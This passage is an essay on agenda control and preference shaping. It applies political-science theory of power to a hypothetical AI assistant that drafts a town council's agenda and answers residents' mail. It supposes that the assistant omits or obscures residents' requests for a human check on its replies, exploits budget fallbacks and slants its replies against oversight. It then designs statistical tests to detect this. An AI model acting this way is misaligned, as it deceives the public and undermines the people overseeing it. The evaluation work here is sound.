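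The original model assumes that voters know what they are voting on. Lupia (1992) found conditions under which any voter uncertainty leaves a choice between the status quo and the setter's favorite policy, and neither has to be close to what the median voter wants. An assistant that writes both the agenda and the briefing papers has some influence over how uncertain the members are.

### Roll rates

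Political scientists who study the US Congress can't rerun a vote, so they look for signs of agenda control in the voting record. A party is "rolled" when most of its members vote against a bill that passes. Its roll rate is the share of final votes on bills in which this happens. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins found that the majority party in the House of Representatives, which controls the agenda, has a far lower roll rate than the minority. They took this as evidence that the majority's leaders block votes on bills that would divide or defeat their party.

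The assistant has no vote, but a tester could count a roll whenever the council passes a measure that reduces the assistant's freedom. Suppose the council passes 60 measures in a year and none of them reduces that freedom. In similar towns where a clerk drafts the agenda, 5 measures in 60 restrict whatever system answers the mail. At that rate, the chance of seeing no such measure among 60 would be (11/12)⁶⁰, or about half of 1 percent.

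This would be a good reason to investigate, but it wouldn't establish agenda control. Perhaps the assistant does its work better than the systems in the other towns and nobody wants to restrict it. A low roll rate can come from blocking measures, defeating them in open votes, or general agreement, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

### RAND's decisive coalitions

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organization RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) look at who could settle a decision rather than who won it. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective choice, and it is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

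They also describe three ways in which AI can reduce people's collective control. Human disenfranchisement leaves fewer people in decision-making roles. AI enfranchisement makes AI systems members of the deciding groups. The remaining pathway is AI agenda control, in which AI systems influence which alternatives reach the people who decide. A council of seven provides an example of each:

| Arrangement | Minimal coalitions | Size | Number that include the assistant |
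|---|---|---|---|
| Seven members, four votes needed | 35 | 4 | 0 |
| Two seats abolished, three of five votes needed | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Assistant has an eighth vote, five votes needed | 56 | 5 | 35 |
| Seven members vote, but only on items the assistant lists | 35 | 5 | 35 |

If the assistant has a vote, it belongs to 35 of the 56 minimal coalitions, and the members can still outvote it. It belongs to every minimal coalition if it controls the agenda instead of voting, because four members can't pass a measure that the assistant keeps off the agenda. Someone who read only the voting rules would put this council in the first row.

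The last row applies only if no item could get through without the assistant. If members can add items themselves, the council is formally back in the first row, but they must know that there is something to add. Boudreaux stresses this in an interview, RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), and calls agenda control the most subtle of the three. People wouldn't know about the options an AI system had left out.

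In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux present this as a point of irreversibility and recommend tracking how far an institution is from it. Counting minimal coalitions isn't enough, because a council that requires unanimity also has only one, consisting of all its members, and that doesn't mean AI has taken it over. Evaluators need the metric for who belongs to the coalition to tell the two cases apart.

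Moon and Boudreaux argue that existing AI evaluations don't assess such effects on human decision-making. They call for benchmarks that do, including some that measure which alternatives reach people. According to the interview, RAND is developing "agency audits" that governments, companies and researchers could use to assess each new model's effects. Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the system handles.

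Override rates are easy to collect but a poor guide to agenda control, because members can't override the omission of an item they have never heard of. If the assistant began dropping every item likely to cause an argument, the override rate would probably fall, and the council might conclude that the assistant's advice had improved.

### AI systems that already select options

Some AI systems already select which options people consider. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a divided group might accept. Participants write down their opinions on a question such as lowering the voting age. One language model drafts many statements, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings to run a simulated election and returns the winning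 statement. Participants can then criticize the statement, and the system revises it.

In the original experiments, people did some of the choosing. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system four times drafted 16 statements and kept the winner of the simulated vote. Participants then ranked the four winners. The system had therefore eliminated 60 of every 64 statements before anyone read them.

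Tessler and colleagues report that participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and that groups were less divided afterward. The first statements weighted minority opinions roughly in proportion to their share of the group, and the revised ones gave them somewhat more weight. The filtering itself seems to have helped, since the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

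Chooi and colleagues object that these results on minorities are averages and guarantee nothing to any particular group. The system counts votes by the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting that can override a large minority to satisfy a slight majority. Chooi and colleagues would give each group veto power in proportion to its size. For example, 30 percent of participants could block a proposed statement if they agreed that more than 70 percent of all possible statements were better.

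This standard is relevant to agenda control because it compares the chosen statement with statements that nobody in the group has read. But Chooi and colleagues define "all possible statements" by how often a source, such as a language model, produces each one. If the model never drafts a statement in favor of the clerk's check, no group can use it to block another statement. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the source must be broadly acceptable to the voters. In their experiments, they asked a language model to answer from the perspectives of randomly chosen voters.

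Blair and Larson (2026) argue in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* that free-form drafting can weaken the organizers' control of the agenda, because participants no longer have to choose from a preset list. But it can also give the language model "a new form of agenda control", because no one can follow how the model decides what to emphasize and what to trade away. Their alternative builds the statement a few words at a time, scores each possible continuation for every participant, and looks for the statement that is best for the least satisfied person. By their measure, the least satisfied participant did better than with the Habermas Machine. The method makes the trade-offs easier to inspect, but a base language model may still propose the continuations and so keep some control over the agenda.

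AI agents that choose on a person's behalf can also narrow the options. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, used data from 1,000 Facebook users and about 110,000 choices. For each user, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, made 50 choices between two pages the user already followed. It did this once as a generic agent and once with a profile of the user. The study compared these choices with a random pick from each pair.

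Both agents favored more popular pages, by 0.21 standard deviations for the generic agent and 0.08 for the personalized one. Both also narrowed the range of topics, by 0.21 standard deviations for the generic agent and 0.31 for the personalized one. These effects are small, and random picks set a high baseline for variety, since a person choosing between the same pages might also have favored some topics.

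In a second study, 348 participants each picked 10 to 15 items from a catalog of 150 movies, books or podcasts. The generic agent's picks were far more mainstream than theirs, by 2.2 standard deviations, but the personalized agent's were less mainstream, by 0.74. Matz and colleagues also varied whether participants saw the catalog in random order or sorted by a generic or personalized ChatGPT. The sorting made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied the participants' own choices were.

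In this study, letting the AI system choose items mattered much more than letting it order them. Order may matter more when time is limited. The participants could browse all 150 items for as long as they liked, but a council that runs out of time after six items may never discuss the seventh. None of the systems in these studies had anything to gain from the options it favored. The studies show that AI systems have opportunities for agenda control and that their selections can be biased, but not that they use these opportunities for their own benefit.

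### A planted-issue test

To find out whether they do, a tester can plant a known set of grievances and vary only whether the AI system has a stake. For example, the tester might write 60 letters to an invented council, five about each of 12 grievances, and ask the system to draft an agenda from them. One grievance is that nobody checks the replies residents receive. The letters are identical in every trial, but the background notes say in half of the trials that the system under test wrote those replies, and in the other half that another company's system did.

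In each trial, the tester records whether the clerk's check appears on the agenda, where it appears, and how it is worded. It also helps to track the other 11 grievances, because if the system lists fewer items of every kind when the notes mention its own work, the cause is probably something other than self-interest.

Suppose the check appears on 90 percent of agendas when the system has no stake. The number of trials needed in each half of the test to detect a fall is roughly

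n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual standards, a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 90 to 80 percent, n is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or 196. Smaller effects need many more trials:

| Appearance rate without and with a stake | Trials needed in each half |
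|---|---|
| 90 and 70 percent | about 60 |
| 90 and 80 percent | about 200 |
| 90 and 85 percent | about 680 |
| 90 and 88 percent | about 3,800 |

The calculation treats the trials as independent. Running one set of letters 200 times might show only how the system handles those letters. A better test would use many sets, with different towns and complaints, and run each with and without the stake. To also test position and wording while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, a tester would need about 260 trials in each half instead of 200.

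### Order, wording and offers

Position matters only if it affects what happens to an item. The tester can have the simulated council stop after six items and count how often it doesn't reach the check. A more demanding test uses the voting cycle. The tester gives the system the three members' rankings, tells it how they vote, and asks it to set the order. If it has no preference, about a third of the orders it chooses should lead to no check. Detecting a rise to 50% would take about 130 trials in each half.

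A system may have innocent habits, such as always putting the cheapest option last, so testers should again compare its choices with those it makes in trials where it has no stake. The tester must also decide beforehand whether the members look ahead when they vote. If they don't, the "no check" option wins by coming last. If they do, it wins when it faces the sample first and the full check comes last. A tester who assumes the wrong kind of voter could mistake a skillful attempt for a harmless one.

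The wording of an agenda item can hide what was requested. "Human review of replies, requested by five residents" and "Correspondence about reply times and manual processing costs" would both count as listing the same item, but a member reading the second would hardly know that anyone wanted human review. The tester can hide any mention of whose replies are at issue and ask readers what the residents want. If fewer readers answer correctly when the system had a stake, its wording has concealed part of the request. Asking other readers how they would vote shows whether the wording also affects the decision.

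Romer and Rosenthal's model suggests a test for budgets. The tester tells the system how much each council member wants to spend on the system's computing, with a median of $50,000, and asks for a single proposal. If the council rejects it, the budget falls back to $20,000 in some trials and $40,000 in others. A system trying to give the council what it wants should propose about $50,000 in both cases, while one exploiting the fallback would propose nearly $80,000 in the first and nearly $60,000 in the second. A sincere belief that more computing is useful would not easily explain why a higher fallback lowers the proposal. The tester can then check whether the system exploits the fallback only when the money is for itself, or also when it is for road repairs.

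### How the tests answer the old objections

Polsby's complaint about the infinite number of things that don't happen has little force here, because the tester wrote the list of 12 grievances and each one either reaches the agenda or doesn't. Wolfinger's worry that researchers find the nondecisions they are looking for is also easier to address, because the tester can publish the list and the size of difference that would count as evidence before running any trials. The trials without a stake show what would otherwise have come up, so nobody has to argue over whether another town is a fair comparison.

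The tester can also see where an item was dropped. The tester has the letters the system received and the agenda it produced, and the system's notes and drafts may show the steps between. If a rule would have kept the item out anyway, the tester can remove the rule and run the trial again.

But the design covers only written demands, so it misses residents who keep quiet because they expect the assistant to ignore them, which was the hardest case in the towns too. A tester could study this by having volunteers write to the assistant over several weeks, then comparing how often they raise a topic again after the assistant has dropped their earlier letters and after it has listed them. A capable system could also fairly easily suspect that an invented council is a test, and it may then behave better than usual.

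### Honest summaries and false alarms

False alarms arise mainly because every summary leaves things out. Suppose an honest assistant omits 10 percent of grievances for ordinary reasons, such as lack of space. If five grievances in a year concern the assistant itself, the chance that it drops at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, about 41 percent. A resident who discovered the omission would be understandably suspicious, but the omission alone would be very weak evidence of agenda control. Human clerks also omit things, so giving them the same letters would show how much omission is normal.

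A difference between trials with and without a stake is much better evidence, but it can also have an innocent cause. An assistant might consider it improper to put items about itself on the agenda, or might treat them as technical matters for the staff. To check this, the tester can add a grievance whose remedy would benefit the assistant, such as residents asking for it to handle more of the town's business. The two explanations predict different appearance rates:

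| Explanation | Check on another system | Check on the assistant | More work for another system | More work for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctance to list items about itself | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Self-interest | 90% | 80% | 90% | 95% |

Even if reluctance is the cause, the council doesn't hear about the check. That is a fault in the agenda, and the council should correct it. Whether the assistant sought this result is a separate question.

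The assistant may also have misunderstood the letters. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models an AI adviser that may ignore some options on a menu, or even recommend one that isn't on it, because it misreads the request. An observer sees only the recommendations, so a preference and a misreading can look the same. The model assumes that adding options to a menu never makes the adviser stop considering an option it considered before.

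On this assumption, a pair of choices can reveal a preference. Suppose the agenda has room for one item. Given only the letters about the clerk's check, the assistant lists the check, so it must have understood them. Given those letters and some about library hours, it lists library hours instead, so it preferred that item. If it never listed the check, the observer couldn't tell whether it disliked the idea or had failed to recognize it.

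The assumption may fail with long documents, because a system can overlook a letter among 300 that it would have noticed among three. Preferring library hours may also simply be good judgment. The tester would still need to repeat the pair of choices with a complaint about the other company's system.

### From the laboratory to the town hall

A real council has no complete list of what its residents want, so it can't calculate how much its assistant has left out. It can keep the original letters and have a clerk trace a random sample of them to the agenda, which gives a fair estimate of how often letters are left off. But if only 1 letter in 100 concerns the assistant, a sample of 200 would contain about two of those, too few to reveal a bias. The council would have to search for letters about the assistant and compare their treatment with that of letters on a similar subject in which the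 assistant has no stake.

Two independent readers can help estimate how many issues both have missed. Suppose a clerk goes through a month's letters and lists 30 issues, a second reader lists 24, and 18 are on both lists. The clerk found 18 of the second reader's 24, or 75 percent. If the clerk also found about 75 percent of all the issues, the letters contain about 40. The two lists together contain 36, so about four are probably missing from both.

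This works only if the readers make different mistakes. If the second reader is another copy of the assistant's model and the clerk relies on the assistant's summaries, they will tend to overlook the same letters, so their lists will agree closely and the estimate will be too low.

With the members' consent, the council could also add invented letters to the real mail, so that it would know exactly what should have come through. It could use only a few without wasting the staff's time. At one invented letter a week, the 400 trials needed to detect a fall from 90 to 80 percent would take almost eight years, but several hundred councils using the same assistant could pool their results and finish in a week or two.

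## The third face: the dispute over shaped preferences

The planted-issue test counts letters that never reach the agenda, so it works only if someone writes letters. After a year of slanted replies from the assistant about human checks, the residents write none and have no hidden grievance. Under Bachrach and Baratz's rule, a researcher would have to presume that the residents agree with the way things are.

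Lukes rejected this rule in 1974. It can't distinguish people who never had a complaint from people whom somebody has talked out of one.

### Why contentment proves little

Bachrach and Baratz accepted that a party has power over people if it stops their complaints from getting a hearing. A party that stops people from forming complaints at all gets the same result with less effort, so it would be odd not to call that power too. An absence of complaints is therefore consistent with both real agreement and very successful power. A researcher who takes it as proof of agreement has, in Lukes's words, ruled out "false or manipulated consensus by definitional fiat".

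Lukes was thinking of ordinary influences such as control of information, the mass media and upbringing. He found examples in Dahl's book on New Haven, where Dahl wrote that leaders shape preferences as well as respond to them, and that schools had subjected almost the whole adult population to some indoctrination. Dahl knew that this happened, but he had no way to use it in his analysis because his method was based on open conflicts.

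The argument shows only that silence is ambiguous. The sociologist Charles Tilly listed reasons people who lose from an arrangement might go along with it. They may be resisting in secret or getting something in return. Pursuing other things they value, such as esteem, may tie them to the arrangement. They may be unaware of their true interests. Force or inertia may hold them in place, or they may lack the means to resist. Lukes thinks all of these play a part, but he identifies the third face only with people's unawareness of their interests.

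Another serious explanation is that people accept an arrangement because they get something in return. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that workers accept capitalism because, and only as long as, they can improve their material conditions under it. He thought a few people could be mistaken about their interests, but that "delusions cannot be perpetuated on a mass scale". Residents who get quick, accurate answers about garbage collection may likewise have decided that a clerk's check isn't worth the wait.

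### What a researcher has to supply

In 1974 Lukes defined the exercise of power as affecting people contrary to their interests, so he needed an account of interests, and he distinguished three. A liberal takes people's interests to be the policies they show they prefer by taking part in politics. A reformist also includes wants that the political system ignores or hides. A radical thinks the system may have produced the wants themselves, and asks what people would want if they were able to choose. Lukes took the radical view and called what people would want under that condition their real interests. He cited a first approximation by the political theorist William Connolly, on which one policy is more in your interest than another if you would choose its results for yourself after experiencing the results of both.

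Lukes added that the people affected must make this choice themselves, under what he called relative autonomy, and in particular independently of the party whose power is in question. The clerk's check is therefore in the residents' real interests if they would choose it after living both with and without it, and without hearing the assistant's commentary.

To show that someone has exercised power of this kind, a researcher has to supply two things:

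- a counterfactual, meaning good reason to think that people would otherwise have wanted or done something else
- a mechanism, meaning the way in which the powerful party brought about the difference

An open conflict shows what people would have done if power had not been exercised over them. If a council member argues for the check and loses, everyone knows what she wanted. Without a conflict, the researcher needs indirect evidence. Lukes thought that Crenson's study of the steel towns had shown both what residents would otherwise have done and how power stopped them, but he admitted that it was an easy case, because hardly anyone wants to be poisoned.

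The Indian caste system was a harder case because people seemed to sincerely accept values that outsiders reject. Lukes looked at what people in low castes did when they saw a chance to rise. According to the sociologist M. N. Srinivas, they often adopted the customs and rites of the Brahmins, the highest caste, although in theory this was forbidden. One could reply that people who try to rise within the caste system accept it. Lukes therefore gave more weight to the fact that the Untouchables, at the bottom, had converted in large numbers to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which offered hope of escape from caste. One of the mass conversions to Buddhism took place in 1956.

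He also recommended studying "abnormal times", an idea he took from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci. When the apparatus of power weakens, people may show what they would have done without it. His example was how Czechs reacted when the state relaxed its controls in 1968.

Episodes like these are good evidence that the earlier quiet wasn't simple agreement. They are weaker evidence that anyone had shaped people's wants, because people who leave as soon as they can may have wanted to leave all along. Lukes himself says such evidence is never conclusive.

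The mechanism is also a problem, because the powerful party may do nothing visible or may not realize what it is doing. Lukes counts effects the party didn't know about as an exercise of power only if it could have found out about them. By this standard, a drug company that sells a dangerous drug exercises power over its customers even if its scientists didn't know of the danger, because they could have tested for it. Cigarette companies did not exercise such power over smokers before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful.

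### Gaventa's mining valley

John Gaventa, a student of Lukes, tried to find both the counterfactual and the mechanism in the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. He reported the results in *Power and Powerlessness* (Gaventa, 1982), first published in 1980. According to *Extending Gaventa*, a later paper on the book, a multinational company called the American Association held most of the valley's land and coal. The valley's people were poor, and Gaventa wanted to know why the valley seemed quiet when one might expect upheaval.

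He looked for times when the powerful had lost some of their hold, to see whether people behaved differently. He also compared communities, and he used the valley's history to trace how people might have come to accept their position. The first two steps provide evidence for the counterfactual, and the third for the mechanism.

Gaventa (2020), in *Beyond the Prepositions*, summarizes what he found under each face of power. Over time, the elites got the decisions they wanted about resources. They gradually used their position to keep issues that threatened their interests off the agenda. Finally, they instilled a sense of powerlessness, so that people accepted an unjust situation. In extreme cases, he argued, people might come to defend it.

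This mechanism is more believable than propaganda alone. People who have lost several open fights, and then found that nobody will hear their complaints, could well stop complaining and eventually stop thinking they have anything to complain about. But a miner who thinks he can't beat the company may be right, and he may still want what he has given up asking for. So the book's evidence of resignation doesn't by itself show that anyone changed what people wanted.

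### Who decides what people really want?

Polsby had attacked the idea of real interests a decade before Lukes's book. If analysts can assign interests to a class, he wrote, they can accuse it of "false class consciousness" whenever it disagrees with them. No observation could then count against their theory. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power part 5* (2013) describes a similar criticism, that Lukes defines interests by hypothetical desires. The political scientist Colin Hay complained in 1997 that Lukes's account turns ordinary people into ideological dupes and puts an enlightened academic in an ivory tower above them.

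Other critics doubted that the counterfactual made sense. Alan Bradshaw argued in 1976 that imagining people without the power in question leads toward a "ridiculously barren, asocial arena". Ted Benton asked in 1981 how a researcher would know that one party had withdrawn enough of its power, or that some third party wasn't exercising power in its place. He also pointed out that the observer decides which imaginary conditions count as free.

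The researcher can answer Bradshaw's objection by finding similar residents whose letters a clerk answers, or who use a different assistant, without having to imagine residents without a society. Benton's third party is a real problem, since the clerk may have opinions too, but the researcher can deal with it by reporting only that residents want the check less than they would have with that clerk, a modest claim that evidence can refute.

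Lukes replied in 2005 that no single list of real interests would settle the matter. What counts as an interest depends on what the researcher is trying to explain, so a study of class compromise might look at material interests and a study of women's seclusion at basic human capabilities. This makes the idea less presumptuous, but it also means two careful researchers could study the same town and disagree about whether anyone there had been subject to this kind of power.

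His other reply is more useful. He reinterpreted "false consciousness" as the result of a power to mislead, which includes censorship, disinformation, and making an arrangement look natural when it could be different. This partly replaces the question of what people should want with the question of what is true. If the assistant tells residents that checks would delay every reply by a week, when the real delay is a day, a researcher can say that it misled them without needing a theory of their interests.

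Lukes doesn't always meet his own standard. In his 2025 preface, published by Circus Bazaar, he describes voters' support for Donald Trump as partly a result of third-face power that works against many of their interests, such as social security and public health. He suggests some mechanisms but gives no evidence of what these voters would otherwise have wanted. He conceded in 2005 that people's many interests can conflict, so a voter may knowingly put something else ahead of social security. He also warns in the 2025 preface that looking for hidden power can lead to unsupported claims and even conspiracy theories.

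### What Lukes gave up

By 2005 Lukes thought his original definition was "entirely unsatisfactory". It tied power to harm, treated each person as having a single set of interests, and considered only pairs in which one party had power and the other did not. He wrote that he had really defined how the powerful get people to comply with domination, which is only one kind of power.

Lukes kept the third face and continued to develop it. He added two chapters to the 2021 edition, which include empirical cases. In the 2025 preface in Circus Bazaar, he describes social and political power as the capacity to secure people's compliance, whether this helps them, harms them or does neither.

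This concession splits the original problem into two questions. The first is whether the assistant changed what residents want so that they go along with something, and the second is whether the change was bad for them. Answering the first requires showing what residents would have wanted without the assistant's influence and how the assistant changed it. Only the second requires an account of the residents' interests, so most of Polsby's objection now applies only to that question.

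But the harm condition had also kept the concept narrow. Without it, the concept covers a doctor who persuades a patient to want an operation and a friend who talks someone into joining a choir, since both have shaped a preference and secured compliance.

### Freeing people from a false view

Benton raised the paradox of emancipation as an objection to Lukes. Suppose a campaigner believes that the assistant has misled the residents and tries to change their minds. If she succeeds, she too has shaped what they want, but if she leaves them alone out of respect for their stated wishes, they remain misled.

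Lukes had considered a version of the problem in 1974, when he asked whether someone could exercise power over people in their own real interests. One answer was yes, but only briefly, because the power relation ends when people recognize those interests. He saw that this answer could give a paternalist "licence for tyranny". The other answer was that people have a real interest in their own autonomy, so overriding their objections can never be in their interests. He found this attractive, but it would make nearly all influence count as power. He chose the first answer, on the condition that the people themselves, not the person exercising power over them, identify their interests.

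Since power no longer has to be harmful on Lukes's account, the campaigner can admit that she has some and be judged by how she uses it. For example, *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley* (Gaventa, 2018) describes how activist researchers documented unequal land ownership in the region, and how two large community organizations grew out of this work. Anyone who doubts a claim about land ownership can check the records, and can accept the claim without accepting the activists' politics.

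This doesn't fully remove the difficulty, because someone still chose to study land ownership instead of, say, the wages the mines had paid. A campaigner can reduce the problem by including the strongest case for the other side and agreeing in advance to accept an unwelcome answer. If the residents learn the true benefits and drawbacks of a clerk's check and still dislike it, the campaigner has no good reason to keep saying that the assistant formed their opinion for them.

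### Quiet that hides dissent

James Scott, who studied peasants and other subordinate groups, thought that most people who seem to consent are pretending. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he collected evidence from slavery, serfdom, caste and prisons. People flattered and obeyed in front of their masters but said what they thought among themselves, in slave quarters, taverns and secret religious meetings. They also expressed these views in public, disguised as jokes, songs and rumors.

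Scott distinguished two versions of the view he attacked. In the thick version, people believe in the values that justify their low position. In the thin version, they merely think that their position is natural or inevitable. He rejected both for the societies he studied. Slaves and peasants imagined a different order, and they rebelled fairly often though they almost always lost. He argued that if they misjudged their situation, they were too hopeful.

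Lukes accepts much of this evidence but thinks it comes from the places most likely to support Scott. Open force gives people an obvious reason to obey, so they don't need to persuade themselves that obedience is right. Scott says something similar, and allows that people may accept their position when they have some prospect of rising or no place to talk freely. Lukes adds that one person can both pretend and believe. For example, someone can accept a ruler's authority and still resent how the ruler uses it.

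A researcher can partly separate hidden views from shaped preferences by asking people privately. Suppose that 10 of every 100 residents openly call for a clerk's check and 30 say in anonymous interviews that they want one. In a similar town where a clerk answers the mail, 60 say so in anonymous interviews. About 20 residents in every 100 are then hiding their view, perhaps because the assistant reads their letters. Preference shaping may explain the gap between 30 and 60, if the towns are otherwise alike and people trust the interviewers equally in both. A researcher who counted only open demands would treat the 20 and the 30 as a single group of 50.

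Scott also applied his criticism to the mining valley, and Gaventa later called it one of the most useful the book had received. By asking why people were quiet, Gaventa may have overlooked resistance that they hid from outsiders, including researchers like him. When he returned to the subject, he was struck by dozens of examples of organizing and resistance that he hadn't observed or that had begun since his study.

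Voting figures can mislead in the same way. In 2016 about 80 percent of voters in the valley's four counties, which had once been mostly Democratic and unionized, chose Trump. Gaventa points out that residents of the region had also built organizations to fight destructive mining and unequal taxes. A single measure of what people want, such as a presidential vote, can't show how they feel about the company that owns the land.

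### Education, advertising and a good argument

Something shapes every preference, but the philosopher Charles Taylor argues that this shaping is not always domination. People generally come to like what they ate as children, and if this meant that their culture dominated them, the word "dominate" would lose its use. He reserves the word for influence that conflicts with some desire, purpose or interest of the person influenced. Lukes agrees, and he rejects the view, often attributed to the French philosopher Michel Foucault, that power forms people so completely that nobody can be more or less free of it.

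Taylor's test works well for adults with settled purposes, but it is harder to apply to young children, who have few purposes for an influence to interfere with. The political scientist Clarissa Hayward compared a school where teachers enforced rules with one where pupils learned to govern themselves by shared norms. She argued that the norms limited pupils at least as firmly as the rules did. Lukes replied that these norms encouraged pupils to criticize rules and confront authority. Both schools shape what pupils want, but the second also gives them the means to question that influence.

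Advertising varies in a similar way. A sign announcing a new bakery tells people about an option. An advertisement that makes shoppers ashamed of their old kitchen creates a want that suits the seller, although shoppers can usually see who is paying for it. "Nudging", or designing choices so that people tend to pick a certain option, is a less visible influence. In Lukes's summary of the dispute over it, as reported by Circus Bazaar, defenders say that nudges help people avoid mistakes, while critics say that they exploit people's biases without their noticing. One alternative is to teach people to understand risks and probabilities, which improves their judgment about many choices instead of steering one.

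Lukes couldn't decide whether persuading people with a good argument is a form of power, and he saw no way to resolve the question. One reason to call it power is that the argument causes people to think something they otherwise wouldn't. But they accept it for its reasons, so one is inclined to attribute the change to those reasons and not to the speaker.

In the council example, it may be enough to ask whether the assistant's reasons would still persuade someone who also heard what it left out. Each of its remarks about human checks could be true, since checks do take time and money. But if it never mentions the errors that checks catch, a year of such remarks can still leave residents with a false picture. A researcher who examined one reply would find a reasonable argument, and would have to read hundreds to notice the omission.

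### Wants that shrink to fit

People's wants can also change without anyone persuading them. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He called the result an adaptive preference. He distinguished it from deliberately learning to be content, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend, because an adaptive preference forms without the person's knowledge or control.

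Lukes repeats an example from the economist Amartya Sen. In 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, a survey in India asked widows and widowers about their health. Only 2.5 percent of the widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5 percent of the widowers, although women were worse off in health and nutrition. Many of the widows had probably come to expect so little that they didn't see their condition as bad. But some may have thought it improper to complain to a surveyor, which would fit Scott's account.

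Elster doubted that rulers could produce contentment of this kind on purpose. He thought it was one of those mental states that resist deliberate attempts to create them, as trying hard to fall asleep keeps a person awake. Lukes saw no reason to think contentment with one's position was such a state. Even if it is, one person may still be able to produce it in another, as a parent can sing a child to sleep.

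In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill described how Victorian girls learned from their earliest years that a good woman was submissive and lived for others. Because wives depended on their husbands for every privilege and pleasure, pleasing men became the main aim of girls' education. Mill thought that men used this influence to keep women obedient. He also noted that more and more women were aware of it, so it was far from completely effective.

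Lukes also argued, against Elster, that power can change what people want even when nobody intends it to. Suppose the council abolishes the clerk's job to save money. Residents can no longer get a human reply, and after a few years they stop wanting one. The council used the first face of power to close an option, and residents' wants changed as a side effect. A mountain that blocks the road to the next town might also make people lose interest in going there, but that doesn't give anybody power over them.

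Reopening the option is a fairly good test in such cases. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women's groups in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh whose members quickly stopped approving of traditions of deference. Lukes regards this as compelling evidence, provided the groups didn't pressure their members.

### Telling shaping from learning

Preference shaping is power when it leads people to want something they otherwise wouldn't, and they therefore go along with the aims of the influencer or someone it serves. A geometry lesson changes what pupils believe but usually doesn't make them give way to anyone. The patient and the choir member do give way, so their cases count as power in Lukes's later sense. Both cases still resemble ordinary learning because each person can hear the reasons, ask someone else and change their mind. The assistant's replies are different if they work only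 while residents don't know what it left out.

| Mark | What a researcher can observe | Does ordinary learning have it? |
|---|---|---|
| People would otherwise want something else | What similar people want without the influence | Yes |
| The new want makes them comply | What the influencer is trying to get, and whether people give way on it | Sometimes |
| The influence relies on falsehood, omission or a hidden source | The messages, the facts, and what people know about the source | Sometimes, by mistake |
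| The want fades when people get fuller information and real alternatives | What they choose afterward | Sometimes |
| The change is against their interests | Only partly, from what they choose after trying both options | Sometimes |

No single mark is enough, but the first four can be checked against ordinary evidence, and together they make a strong case that someone has used power to mislead. The last depends on a judgment about which choices show a person's interests, so a researcher should report it separately.

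The fourth mark can fail in both directions. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu thought that early experience of domination settles into people's habits, including how they stand and speak, so learning the truth may change little. If so, a want that survives full information could still be the product of power. In the other direction, people who learn that the assistant had something to gain may reject even the true things it told them. A researcher should therefore give one group the missing facts and another the same facts plus the assistant's motive. If only the second group changes its mind, the residents may be reacting to the motive rather than to anything the assistant hid about human checks.

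Gaventa had to reconstruct decades of influence from the surviving evidence of the valley's history. The assistant's replies from its year of correspondence are all on file, so a researcher can read exactly what it told the residents about human checks and count how often it mentioned the errors those checks catch.

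## Tests for preference shaping by AI systems

To learn whether the assistant's replies changed what residents want, a tester has to study the residents as well as the file, and decide what kind of change to look for. Researchers have run several large experiments on how AI systems change people's minds, but most measured opinions about policies or choices between products, which are quite different from the preferences Lukes meant.

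### Beliefs, choices and values

Suppose a resident who used to support the clerk's check now opposes it. She may have a new belief, for example that a check would delay every reply by a week. She may have made a different choice without changing her mind, perhaps signing a petition against the check because the assistant had drafted the petition and signing was easy. Or her values may have changed, so that a quick reply now matters more to her than a correct one.

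Any of these could lead her to go along with an unchecked assistant, and Lukes counted misleading people as part of the third face. But they call for different remedies. Giving her the true figure should change her mind if she only has a false belief about the delay, but it won't if her values have changed.

Asking whether she supports the check can't separate the three. A tester can learn more by stating the facts in the question, such as "If a check delayed every reply by one day and caught three wrong replies in every hundred, would you want it?" The tester then varies the delay to find the longest one each resident would accept. If residents who wrote to the assistant accept one day and similar residents elsewhere accept three days, the two groups weigh speed and accuracy differently, which is a difference in values. If both groups accept three days, but those who wrote to the assistant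 think the real delay is a week, they differ in their beliefs. This method works only to the extent that people answer based on the facts they are given, and some won't.

### Compared with what?

An induced preference shift is the difference between what people prefer after exposure to a system and what they would have preferred under some baseline. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues developed the idea for software that picks items for a user's feed.

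The subtraction is easy, but the choice of baseline is not. Suppose residents' average support for the clerk's check, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 40 after a year of the assistant's replies. The shift could then be any of these:

| Baseline | Support under the baseline | Induced shift |
|---|---|---|
| The same residents a year earlier | 60 | −20 |
| Similar residents who got no replies on the subject | 52 | −12 |
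| Similar residents who read a balanced leaflet | 48 | −8 |
| Similar residents whose clerk dislikes checks | 35 | +5 |

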